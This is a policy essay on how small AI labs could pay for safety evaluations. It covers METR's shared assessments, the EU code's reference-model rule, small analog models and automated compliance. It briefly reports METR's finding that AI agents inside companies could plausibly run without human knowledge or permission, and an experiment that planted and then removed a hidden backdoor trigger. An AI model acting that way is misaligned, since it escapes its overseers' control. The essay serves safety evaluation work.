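
Some of the shared work in AI is already free. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the open-source release of Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, which at least one government unit was expected to use. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that need a safety framework, is in the public domain. A later version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws on the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. A small lab can copy most of the wording, but it still needs staff to carry out the commitments.

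Public tests have problems that public software doesn't. Models may have been trained on the answers, and a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. Government institutes such as the UK's AISI can keep their tests private and run them at taxpayers' expense, but they choose which models to test.

In the EU, small and medium-sized companies that must arrange outside evaluations can ask the European Commission's AI Office for help. The Office "may provide support or resources", but it doesn't have to. The chairs who led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that it would lose the best people to other employers if it used ordinary recruitment methods.

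Industry bodies can share methods among their members, but the members tend to be large. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they limited membership to companies that develop frontier models.

### One assessor for four companies

METR tested a shared assessment in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop.

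METR could reuse one method for four companies and took no payment from them. The remaining cost fell partly on donors and partly on the companies, whose staff put "substantial effort" into working out the process with METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. If the risk assessments used $5 million and covered four companies, they would cost donors about $1.25 million per company.

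No small lab took part. METR says it aims to judge whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a serious near-term risk, so it has little reason to assign scarce staff to a lab that adds little to that risk.

The exercise also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left without the public knowing, and they could remove private information about themselves from the report. METR admits that the need for good working relationships affected its judgement and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Requiring the companies by law to take part would reduce this dependence, but someone would then have to decide how to fund the assessor.

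Some companies now pay for evaluation directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or eight times what Scott Alexander assumed a leading developer would spend on testing per year. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

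The money may help small labs by training evaluators they can later hire, or hurt them by raising the pay of the few experts available now. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says it wants evaluators to have experience with frontier models and no financial dependence on the company they assess, and few organisations meet both conditions.

Pooled funding helps small labs only if contributions rise with a lab's size. Suppose ten developers fund a $20 million pool. If they contribute equally, each pays $2 million, which could ruin a small lab. If they pay in proportion to revenue, a lab with 0.1 percent of the group's revenue pays $20,000.

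Developers can share methods more easily than findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Another lab therefore can't learn much about its own model from the published version.

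### Relying on tests of another model

If a model has passed a full assessment, a second model with no greater abilities and equally good safeguards should be safe too. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned this idea into a rule for providers that use the EU's voluntary code. A provider may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it can show all of the following for the risk in question:

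1. The reference model was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has the report.
2. The provider knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.
3. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
4. The new model scores no higher on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter.
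5. Nothing else known about either model suggests an unacceptable or materially higher risk.

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to hire outside evaluators for that risk. It may also be excused from publishing summaries of its framework and model reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It still has to run the benchmarks and leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

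A stronger model can be a misleading reference if its safety depends on safeguards. Suppose a leading company's model could explain how to make a dangerous virus, but filters reliably block such requests. A small lab's model may be somewhat less capable of this and still be more dangerous if it has no filters. The fifth condition is meant to catch such cases, which low benchmark scores alone would not reveal.

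The provision probably helps large developers more than small ones. Under the code, a provider counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that releases a flagship model and three weaker versions can therefore pay for one outside assessment and rely on it for all four. A lab with a single model has no other model of its own to refer to, and OpenAI won't share its weights with that lab.

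An open model such as DeepSeek-R1, which has been available to download since January 2025, before the code was published, might serve as the reference instead. But downloading the weights doesn't reveal the training data, so a lab would need a wide safety margin. DeepSeek-R1 is also a poor reference for a lab that wants to sell a competitive product in late 2026, because the lab's new model would score higher. A more recent open model would help only if its developer had completed the full assessment and shared enough information about it.

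The code offers two other kinds of relief. A provider can use something less than the state of the art if that is enough to rule out a risk "conclusively". This is a demanding standard, but it may let a lab far behind the leaders use easier tests. A provider may also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't appoint qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. It's unclear whether this exception covers a lab that finds the available evaluators too expensive.

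### Small public versions of large models

Large labs could also make safety research cheaper for everyone else. In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters as the original. The developer would train it first on the same data, then on the large model's answers (distillation).

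They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for training and $12,290 for distillation. That is about 0.1 percent of the cost of a $100 million model, or 0.2 percent if staff costs double the bill. It would be less than 1 percent of the cost of even a $14 million training run, which is just above the EU's threshold.

The proposal depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into a model with half a billion parameters, then found a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity) that stopped the trigger from working. They translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to less than 5 percent. Another group transferred adjustments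 from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

These results are encouraging, but the larger models were still tiny compared with frontier models, and someone who co-wrote the proposal led the first experiment. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

Analogs would be more useful for developing safety methods than for meeting a duty to test. If an analog can't plan a cyberattack, that is little evidence that the full model can't, because the developer made the analog weaker on purpose. A small lab could borrow a better way to remove a hidden trigger, but it would still have to test what its own model can do.

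### Having AI do the work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI progress will make AI rules cheaper to follow. O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and Frazier works on AI law at the University of Texas. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

They argue that AI agents are learning to do more and more of the work that people do on computers, which includes much compliance work. Agents could run evaluations, search other models for weaknesses, watch for security incidents, write required reports, keep up with changes in the law and train staff. If so, any given level of safety will become cheaper to reach. In the interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier said that a start-up might pay outside lawyers $5,000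 to update its privacy policy, while a typical start-up spends about $55,000 a month in total. An AI system that did this for $50 would save a typical start-up 9 percent of a month's spending.

O'Keefe and Frazier exclude three kinds of work:

- Physical security, because software can't guard a data centre.
- Red-teaming that has to involve people, although AI could help them work faster.
- Mandatory waiting periods, such as a rule that a developer may not publish a model's weights for six months.

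These exclusions matter for small labs because the costs that remain after automation, such as guarding a site, may be closer to fixed costs than the ones it removes. A six-month wait may do little harm to a company that sells access to its models, but it could put a start-up out of business if its only product is a model that customers download.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

Cheaper compliance in the future doesn't help a firm that has to obey a rule now. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

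Their example is an invented law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that makes an untrained person 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. Finding out whether a model meets that description now takes a lot of expert work. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test existed which

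- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones,
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model, and
- gives a summary that a person can easily check.

At that price, the test would cost the developer of a $10 million model 0.1 percent of its computing bill, the same share that Alexander estimated for a $25 billion training run. This clause would cap the price of the test for every firm, whereas a compute threshold exempts small firms. The cap wouldn't cover the staff time needed to arrange the test or anything the developer had to do if its model failed.

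The 1 percent limits would be hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, evaluators would have to try it on about 300 independent examples without a single miss:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Nobody has 300 models known to help beginners make pathogens, so the Secretary would have to rely on weaker evidence or wait, perhaps indefinitely.

Even an accurate test would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test with 1 percent error rates would flag nearly all of those 10 and about 10 harmless ones. About half of the flagged models would be harmless, but their developers would need an expensive human review to clear them, and small labs would find that hardest to afford.

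O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the trigger could delay a rule too long, because AI may become dangerous before it becomes good at compliance. Until then the rule would not bind anyone, even large companies that could easily pay for manual tests. A law could avoid this by applying to the largest developers immediately and to the others once the automated test is available.

### Who gets the tools, and what they miss

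Large labs would probably have the best compliance tools first, since they use their most capable models internally before selling access to them. If a rule is delayed until a compliance tool exists, they could also influence when it takes effect, because a company that doesn't want the rule has little reason to build the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier hope that the delay clause would instead create a market for such tools. They suggest subsidies for small labs, early access to restricted models for firms that build compliance tools, and waiting for several competing suppliers before giving approved tools legal weight.

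A head start in AI matters less if compliance requirements stay the same, because the price of any given AI ability falls quickly and small labs can soon buy what the leaders had. If a $2.5 million testing bill fell by half for everyone, the savings would equal 1.25 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.005 percent of the cost of a $25 billion run. But if regulators raise their standards as the leaders' tools improve, small labs could always have to meet current requirements with older methods.

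A more serious problem is that automated tests may measure the wrong thing. In the interview, Rozenshtein raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. A developer could train its model to pass the test without making it safer. Frazier replied that the tool would only collect information about what a firm was already doing, and would not reward the firm for changing its behaviour to suit the test.

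That reply works for paperwork, but not for a test that decides whether a developer may export its model, because the developer is rewarded for passing. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest other rewards too, such as fewer inspections for firms that use approved tools, or a presumption that those firms have obeyed the law. They would deny these rewards to firms that mislead the tool, but regulators would first have to notice the deception.

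The tests may also fail when nobody is trying to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic found it hard to decide between them. An automated tool could gather such evidence more cheaply, but someone would still have to judge it.

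The EU's code lets providers use automated tests for quick checks during development, but it requires a qualified team for the full assessment before release and suggests giving that team at least 20 working days in most cases. Automation can lower the team's costs but can't replace it.

### Compared with an exemption

| Approach | What a small lab still pays | Who pays the rest | Safety work on the lab's model |
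|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Its own staff time and running costs | Donors, taxpayers or other developers | Full tests, if an evaluator accepts the lab |
| Relying on another model's tests | Benchmarks and a comparison | The reference model's developer | A lighter check |
| Automated compliance | A fee, plus the work AI can't do | Nobody, if AI really reduces the work | Full tests, once good tools exist |
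| Exemption | Nothing | Nobody | Whatever the lab chooses to do |

An exemption is the only one of these that reliably brings a small lab's cost to zero, and it needs no new institution. Its price is the harm that the tests would have prevented. Let c be the cost of a test, L the damage from an accident or attack, and r the amount by which the test lowers the probability of that damage. The test is worth its cost if

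r × L > c

A $500,000 test that could help prevent $1 billion of damage is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that damage by more than 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The developer's size doesn't appear in the formula. If a small lab's model is as dangerous as a large company's, exempting the lab gives up the same benefit, and having someone else pay for the test would be better than an exemption. A subsidy only moves the cost, whereas sharing or automating tests also lowers c, which makes more tests worth running.

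For a weak model, r may be close to zero, because people can already download others that are just as capable. Exempting it then gives up very little. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter made a similar argument. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the threshold, or to let providers show quickly that their models were not among the most advanced.

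The difficult case is a small lab with a highly capable model, which DeepSeek showed is possible. Exempting labs with low revenue would leave such a model untested, but the full duties might cost more than the lab could afford. A law could instead require a cheap automated check of every model above a low compute threshold, and use a pooled fund to pay for a full assessment of any small lab's model that did unexpectedly well. Any dangerous model that the check missed would not get a full assessment, so the check would have to be strict enough to flag some harmless models too.
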